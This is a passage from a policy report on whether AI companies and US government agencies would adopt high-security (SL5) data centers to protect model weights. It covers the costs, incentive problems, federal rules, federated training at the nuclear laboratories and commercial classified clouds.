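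These numbers are illustrative. A company could raise the limit by compressing the text or sending answers without the model's intermediate reasoning, but it still could not serve millions of customers this way. Many customers also want models that search live databases or work with outside software, which requires more connections.

The best argument that a company might adopt SL5 voluntarily is that a cap on a model's output is less of a burden when only the company's own staff use the model. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users of SL5 to be companies close to automating AI research, since the most valuable use of a model might then be internal work. A few hundred researchers need far less output than the public does, and a company that never releases a model loses no customers by isolating it.

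Even then, the rules would slow researchers down. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so an engineer would have to test new code and get it signed before using it to fix a training run. Two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be in the secure area at all times, and anyone without that vetting would need an escort. Companies have already tried to protect their freedom to experiment. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked the White House not to let its testing framework interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, and that the White House agreed.

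The SIDC would also do little to prevent the theft of a model if the company kept serving customers from copies in ordinary data centers, because a thief would target the least secure site. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models through all three major cloud providers and on several kinds of chip, according to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

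The SIDC does not train models either, so the weights would exist elsewhere before they arrived. The Task Force's standard does cover training, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that it might make training across several sites infeasible. It would keep each enclave in one building, with no direct network link to other enclaves, and would make staff carry large transfers on encrypted storage devices. Some companies train one model across several sites, and NIST describes a dedicated fiber network that Microsoft built for this purpose.

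A data center that protects model weights can still leave the company's research ideas exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, concludes that keeping research know-how from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

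RAND and the Task Force seem to disagree about whether the hardware is ready. RAND thinks that builders could make an SIDC now with proven technologies, but Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial AI chips still fall short of SL5. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, some protections depend on a separate processor, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Both may be right, because RAND's facility has a much narrower job. But a company that wanted to train models at SL5 would have to persuade chip makers to change their designs years in advance. A company would also learn little about its other chips from a demonstration that used only one kind.

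### What companies have committed to

AI companies' public commitments on weight security were far below SL5 when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or disgruntled employees. He wrote that OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

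Nevo helped create the SL scale and wants the government to fund SL5, so he has a reason to emphasize the gap. A company's actual security may also be better than its public promises. Companies revise these frameworks, so his review is weak evidence of their security in late 2026. However, no leading company appears to have publicly committed to SL5 since his review.

Anthropic has explored one part of such a design, confidential inference, in which hardware keeps a user's data and the model's weights encrypted outside a protected area of the computer. The company described this as one component of its effort to protect its models and cited RAND's work on weight theft, but said it was too soon to know what designs would follow. Companies are more likely to adopt confidential inference than the whole data center design because it doesn't require them to cut their outside connections or stop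 updating their software.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Audits could push companies toward better weight security if the auditors checked it against a published standard. But *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. A company that promised SL5 and fell short could face legal trouble that a rival would avoid by making no promise.

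### Two incentive problems

Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies spend less on security than would be best for society. The first is an externality, meaning that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not change. The second is competition, because a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind.

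An example shows how these problems combine. Suppose two AI companies are equally matched, and a foreign state has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing each company's best model. A secure data center would reduce that chance to 2 percent but cost $1 billion a year more than an ordinary one. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. If only one company adopted the design, its products would improve more slowly, and it would also lose $1.5 billion a year in profit to its rival.

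The 8-point drop in risk is worth $0.4 billion a year to the company (8 percent of $5 billion) and $3.6 billion to everyone else (8 percent of $45 billion). The results below are in billions of dollars a year, compared with neither company adopting the design.

| | Company A | Company B | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A adopts | −2.1 | +1.5 | +3.6 | +3.0 |
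| Both adopt | −0.6 | −0.6 | +7.2 | +6.0 |

Society gains most if both companies adopt the design, but both would lose money, and a company that adopted it first would lose the most. This result depends on the invented numbers. A company would adopt the design alone if it expected a theft to cost it more than about $31 billion, which is conceivable for the most valuable AI companies. Nobody has published real estimates of these costs.

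### What could change the payoff

The next table applies several changes to the same example, again in billions of dollars a year for each company that adopts the design.

| Change | One company adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| A demonstration cuts the extra cost of the building from $1 billion to $0.7 billion | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Government contracts bring each secure company $1 billion in extra profit | −1.1 | +0.4 |
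| A serious theft raises the estimated risk to 30 percent, which the building would cut to 6 percent | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| All three | 0 | +1.5 |

A demonstration alone has the smallest effect because it does nothing about the harm to others or the lost sales. It could still make the other changes easier, since officials will hesitate to require a design that nobody has built.

DOD has some leverage over AI companies as a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight of them to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These companies already accept strict conditions for the copies DOD uses. To change how they protect their other copies, DOD would have to make the security of every copy a condition of the contract.

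Companies can refuse DOD's terms, however. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. The secretary of defense labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed. A company that makes most of its money from the public might also decide that the contracts aren't worth the cost of SL5. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests the more modest condition of requiring contractors to report security incidents.

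**Law.** The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs DOD to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it buys. These standards are a purchasing condition, so they affect only DOD's suppliers. A law that covered every leading US company would do more, because no company would lose sales to a domestic rival by complying, though foreign rivals could still gain. In the example, each company would lose $0.6 billion under such a law, instead of the $2.1 billion it would lose by adopting the design first.

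Such a law does not seem close to passing. When the White House announced the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight after the Democratic gains in the November elections, but hearings don't require companies to build secure data centers.

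NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance for companies, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. Its recommendations include logging users' queries, checking every request inside the network, encrypting data while chips process it, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. These measures would make ordinary data centers more secure but are much less demanding than SL5. The draft does not cover much of what makes the SIDC unusual, because NIST left the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate project.

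The draft could become more important later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that federal contracts already require companies to follow earlier NIST guidance that began as advice. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as additions to one of those documents, SP 800-53, so an agency could copy its requirements into contracts fairly easily. At a July workshop, Thiergart presented the SL5 standard and a RAND researcher presented one for SL3 (NIST, 2026). Agencies would probably require SL3 first, because it is meant to stop criminals and insiders and would disrupt companies less.

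The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory license.

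The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log all access, and possibly limit use by the company's own staff.

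If so, companies would get used to restrictions like those of a secure data center, but only for 30 days. The model would then go to customers through ordinary data centers, so the framework gives companies little reason to build a permanent SL5 facility. The early-access agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the same limit. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier. CAISI examines what a model can do, not how well the company guards it.

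An insurer could charge AI companies less for better security, but it would need to know how often thieves steal model weights and how much a secure building reduces the risk. Few such thefts are publicly known. A standard policy would also cover mainly the company's own losses, so its price would not reflect most of the harm to others.

Companies might change their minds quickly if a foreign state stole a leading model and the public found out. In the example, both companies would then gain if both adopted the design, but each would still do better by letting its rival go first, so they would probably need a binding agreement or a law. A theft might also push companies toward cheaper fixes, depending on how it happened. If the thief had copied a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which NIST calls a distillation attack, a more secure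 building for the weights would not have helped.

### The case for an option held in reserve

A demonstration could still be worth paying for even if no company adopted the design at first, because a country that suddenly needed SL5 could not build it quickly. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies must plan secure buildings and chips years ahead.

The value of such an option depends on four things: the chance that the country will need it, the chance that the pilot's lessons will still apply by then, the time the pilot saves, and the benefit of each year saved. A pilot is worth its cost if

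chance of need × chance the lessons still apply × years saved × yearly benefit > cost of the pilot

The case for a demonstration depends heavily on how much time it would save. Suppose the pilot costs $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of staying relevant, and each year of earlier adoption is worth the $6 billion from the example. If the pilot saves three years, it pays off when the chance of needing it is above 11 percent. If it saves only six months, the chance has to be above 67 percent.

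A company could switch within the Task Force's goal of six months only if it already had shielded buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff. It would have to pay for most of these before deciding to use them, so given the incentives above, it may never make the investment. A government pilot would save the company some design work and mistakes, but not the construction time.

Nevo's emergency facility avoids part of this problem, because the government would pay for it and could move a critical model in as soon as the building was ready. A usable building is a better reserve than a set of plans, even though this one would have room for only a small amount of inference and the company would have to trust the government with its model. Moving the model would also come too late if someone had already stolen the weights from the data center where they were trained.

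### The case against

If RAND is right that an SIDC could be built with proven technologies, companies would learn little from a demonstration that only confirmed this. The main obstacles would be cost and competition, which a successful test does not remove. Governments might get more for their money by improving parts that companies already want, such as encrypted processing, or by helping chip makers design chips that resist physical attacks. Companies could use these parts immediately, and they would also be useful later in a full SL5 facility.

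The reserve would lose value as chips changed, while its running costs continued every year. Companies could also put off improving their own security by pointing to the pilot as proof that the country was prepared.

These objections are strongest against a pilot that tests only whether attackers can get in. A company deciding whether to adopt the design would also need to know how many tokens the facility produces compared with ordinary servers, how long it takes to install a new model, and how many hours engineers lose waiting for approval. No SL5 facility is publicly known to exist, so nobody can yet measure these effects. A pilot that ran a company's own model, with the company's engineers working under the restrictions, could replace the invented numbers in the payoff example with real ones. Even if the company then declined the full design, it would know which parts disrupted its work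 little enough to keep.

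## Would government agencies adopt one for their own AI?

Government agencies are more likely than AI companies to run their AI in a data center like RAND's SIDC, because they already do much of their work in guarded, isolated facilities. But the public cases suggest that most agencies would rent one from a company instead of taking over a prototype that another office built. The main exception is a training method that the three US nuclear weapons laboratories developed for themselves and then put into use.

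No agency is publicly known to run an SL5 data center, so the evidence comes from the most similar projects. None of them tests a complete design against the kind of attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

### What agencies would find easier

Agencies that handle secrets already work under the isolation, staff vetting and slow software changes that a company would have to accept if it moved into an SL5 building. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), hardware for classified work has to sit in a facility cleared for the data, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. An agency therefore can't rent part of an ordinary commercial cloud for that work.

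Agencies also have to follow security rules that companies can treat as advice. An official who wanted stronger protection for a model could refuse to sign its authorization to operate until the owner provided it.

An agency doesn't lose customers when it restricts its AI, but its staff get less done. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. DOD's AI portal, GenAI.mil, did not let the official build AI agents or connect a model to an email inbox. This is only one person's account, and the official did not say how much of the gap came from security rules. Still, it suggests that agencies would reserve an even stricter facility for their most sensitive work.

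### Agencies rarely own the models they use

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was among the few language models approved for DOD's classified networks. It became available there through a 2024 deal with the data analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir ran the software platform and Amazon ran the cloud service, so DOD depended on outside companies for both the model and the hardware it ran on.

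After its dispute with Anthropic over military use, DOD replaced Claude quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10, 2026, that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He called it a mistake to rely on a single model because the leading model changes every month or perhaps every week. DOD also offers several models on GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

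A secure data center for DOD would therefore have to run models from several companies and replace them often, which would be hard because the software in RAND's design is fixed. It would also protect only DOD's copy of each model, but that copy would be harder to tamper with, and outsiders could not read the questions analysts ask it.

### A prototype the nuclear laboratories put to use

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. Each holds data that it cannot easily share with the other two. Commercial language models were not trained on this data and often answer questions about NNSA's work poorly.

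In 2025 the laboratories built a prototype that trains one model on all three collections without moving the data. This technique, called federated training, works in rounds:

1. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the same model on its own data.
2. Each sends its updated weights, but none of the data, to a central server.
3. The server averages the three sets of weights. If one particular weight came back as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the laboratories had used equal amounts of data, its new value would be 0.4.
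4. The server sends the averaged model back to the laboratories, and the next round begins.

Sandia led the project, and NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program paid for it. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, the program's executives at the three laboratories signed a single memorandum of understanding that covered data management and the transfer of weights.

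By September 2026 the laboratories had made the workflow ready for production and deployed it on classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. They had also used it to train models on their own restricted data, as Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production*.

The researchers tested the prototype on public scientific papers, using versions of Meta's Llama model with up to 70 billion parameters. One copy of the largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which strained the shared computers that coordinated the training. Laboratory staff and the developers of the training software solved this by compressing the weights and sending them in pieces. They also learned that long runs must be able to resume after a failure. Every round still has to wait for the slowest site.

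Of the government-built prototypes covered here, this one has come closest to deployment. It also has a sponsor with a lasting need. An NNSA program director said the agency would require "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on classified data. But Kotevska and colleagues, two of whom work at Sandia, do not say how often the laboratories use the workflow or how long its funding will last.

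The handover was easy partly because the laboratories that built the prototype also wanted to use it, and they could run it on supercomputers that NNSA already had. A new kind of data center would need money and construction before anyone could use it.

Federated training also addresses a different threat from the one behind SL5. It keeps the data apart but sends copies of the weights between sites in every round, over encrypted connections. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would not allow such direct network links between weight enclaves. Weights can also reveal information about the data they were trained on, and Kotevska and colleagues list measuring that leakage in large deployed systems as an unsolved problem. The laboratories manage the remaining risk with other controls and with reviews before any release. They adopted the method despite a known gap, which is easier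 when the same agency owns the data and the machines and bears the risk.

### Commercial clouds for classified work

NNSA turned to a commercial supplier, Amazon, for its general computing. In June 2026 it announced a cloud environment with the company, the first with agency-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). The cloud connects NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites, and will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. NNSA says the cloud supports work including engineering and simulation. However, the Wilson Center, a Washington research organization, reports in its audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) that NNSA publishes no figures on use or performance.

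The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that DOD and the intelligence agencies also run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. In past years they had not budgeted enough for facilities that could house the latest chips. Amazon has since announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The credits make renting cloud capacity look cheaper than building facilities, at least until they run out.

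CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, wants to enter this market. In July 2026 it announced that it would work with Leidos, a large defense contractor, on a classified AI cloud for DOD and the intelligence agencies (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would put its platform in data centers accredited for highly classified work. Leidos would handle cyber operations, help with accreditation and fit the service to each agency's needs.

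The announcement calls the features "envisioned" and says that federal appropriations will help determine what the companies deploy. The companies had not yet signed definitive agreements, according to The Next Web, so this was a plan for a service that agencies might later pay for. CoreWeave has a commercial reason to pursue it because much of its $99.4 billion in future orders comes from a few large customers.

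NNSA's and CoreWeave's announcements both describe commercial technology adapted to existing rules for classified work, which set a lower standard than SL5. Neither mentions using ideas from a government security prototype.

### A shared sandbox and a plan for secret training

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, offers agencies a place to experiment without buying their own machines. MITRE (2026) describes its Federal AI Sandbox as a computer in Virginia with 248 Nvidia H100 chips, built in partnership with Nvidia and running since late 2024. Any agency that sponsors MITRE's work can use it, though MITRE (2026) does not say what agencies pay.

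The sandbox is in routine use, but mostly for prototypes. Early projects include weather modeling, government benefits and the defense of critical infrastructure. MITRE names none that an agency has moved into its own operations, and each project would still need an owner and a budget to get there. The sandbox is approved for sensitive but unclassified information, so it could not host the work that most needs an SL5 building.

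DOD's plan to train models on classified data would give it a stronger reason to use such a building. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defense official. DOD would put a copy of a company's model and the classified data in an accredited data center. At the time of the report, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. DOD would keep ownership of the data, which company employees would see only rarely and with a security clearance. DOD planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

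The report did not specify who would pay for the sites or own the trained models. Ownership would matter a great deal because training can store parts of the data in the weights. Someone who stole the weights might obtain surveillance reports as well as a capable model. Because DOD would suffer much of the damage, it would have a much stronger incentive to guard its copy than it has with an ordinary commercial model.

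| Case | Who pays | Who owns or runs it | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | NNSA | The three laboratories | In use on classified machines, but how often is unknown |
| NNSA's classified cloud | NNSA, as the customer | Amazon supplies the infrastructure | Open, with no usage figures |
| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud | Agencies, if Congress provides money | The two companies | No, only announced |
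| Federal AI Sandbox | Not stated | MITRE | Yes, for experiments |
| Classified training sites | Not reported | DOD would own the data, and the owner of the models is unclear | No, only planned as of March 2026 |

### Who would install and check new safeguards

An agency that wants a new safeguard also needs people who can install it and check that it works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines DOD's capacity for Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It does not focus on protection against theft. DOD's central AI office writes the guidance, while the military services and defense agencies carry it out and find the staff.

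As of February 2026, DOD had reported 378 uses of AI. That month, the office overseeing Responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That is 126 uses for each filled post, though the ratio exaggerates each person's workload because the services do most of the checking. Still, such a small staff can offer little central help to a service that runs into trouble.

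Coordination within DOD has also been weak. The council that brings the services together on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings on the blog Bot Mutiny. During that time, Air Force officials had trouble getting other parts of DOD to share their practices. Weak coordination could also keep a safeguard that worked in one service from spreading to the others.

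GAO also asked ten DOD organizations about one AI use each. In four cases, no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten cases are weak evidence about the other 368, but they show that DOD applies even its existing safeguards inconsistently. DOD agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage. The shortage dates back to at least 2023, when GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that DOD could not fully identify its AI workforce.

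These problems are a reason to build security into shared facilities. If every project had to install its own protection, DOD would need hundreds of approvals, plus staff to maintain each system. A single secure data center could protect many models with one trained staff, but it would not protect models that run on drones or ships. The offices that guard DOD's classified facilities may also be better staffed than the one GAO examined.

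### What agencies can demand from suppliers

DOD can require its suppliers to protect AI systems instead of installing the protection itself. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the department to write AI security requirements into its contracts. The requirements must address theft, tampering and insider threats, and they apply to companies that develop, store or host AI systems for DOD. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

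The law defines the technology to protect as an AI system that DOD acquires and its associated components, including model weights and details of the methods used to develop the system. Read broadly, this definition could cover a supplier's own copies of the weights as well as the copy on DOD's networks, which would give DOD a way to address theft from the supplier's data centers. But the law also requires DOD to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so suppliers would have grounds to resist the broad reading.

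Even the strictest requirements need only provide protection similar to national security systems, the government's category for its classified and most sensitive military computers. Agencies already know how to meet that standard, which makes the rules easier to adopt, but the standard is probably well below SL5. A successful SL5 demonstration could give DOD a reason to ask for stronger protection.

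The rules may take years. Congress set no deadline for them and asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. DOD's general security program for contractors began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and was not final until autumn 2025. Provisions that need new procurement rules can take two to four years or longer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Section 1513 became law in December 2025, so on that estimate its requirements could arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, or later. DOD might save time by extending the existing contractor program, as the law directs.

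### Taking over a prototype or buying a service

An agency could adopt a secure data center design by taking over the prototype or by buying a commercial service that uses the prototype's ideas. The cases suggest that agencies are more likely to buy. Amazon already hosts most of the classified AI models, and NNSA chose a commercial cloud for its general work in the same year that its laboratories put their own training method into use. Buying avoids some obstacles that stop other prototypes, because the supplier builds and maintains the system and the agency can often pay from its operating budget.

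However, these cases show only that agencies buy computing this way, not that protective ideas pass from government prototypes into commercial services. A cloud provider must meet the accreditation rules but has little reason to add one-way data links or strict limits on outgoing data unless a customer demands them. A demonstration could help by showing contracting officers what to demand and roughly what it costs.

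The laboratories' federated training is the strongest evidence for taking over a prototype. The case for building in-house, at least for software that runs on existing machines, would be stronger if other agencies adopted the method or if NNSA still paid for it several years from now.

A government-owned building that grew out of a pilot would be stronger evidence against the preference for buying. The national security memorandum of June 2026 gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for access to advanced computing. According to Crowell & Moring, the roadmap was to include commissioning high-security AI facilities. Commissioning a facility could still mean paying a company to build and run it.

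Construction has been slow. In late August 2026, the Wilson Center found no completed data centers that it could attribute to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NNSA had chosen the company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, but they had not reached a final agreement.

The case for buying would also weaken if the commercial services ran into trouble, for example if CoreWeave and Leidos never signed their agreements or NNSA's cloud attracted few users. The public record probably overrepresents commercial services, because companies advertise their government work while intelligence agencies seldom describe their own facilities. An agency could already have adopted a secure design in secret, and the public evidence would look the same.
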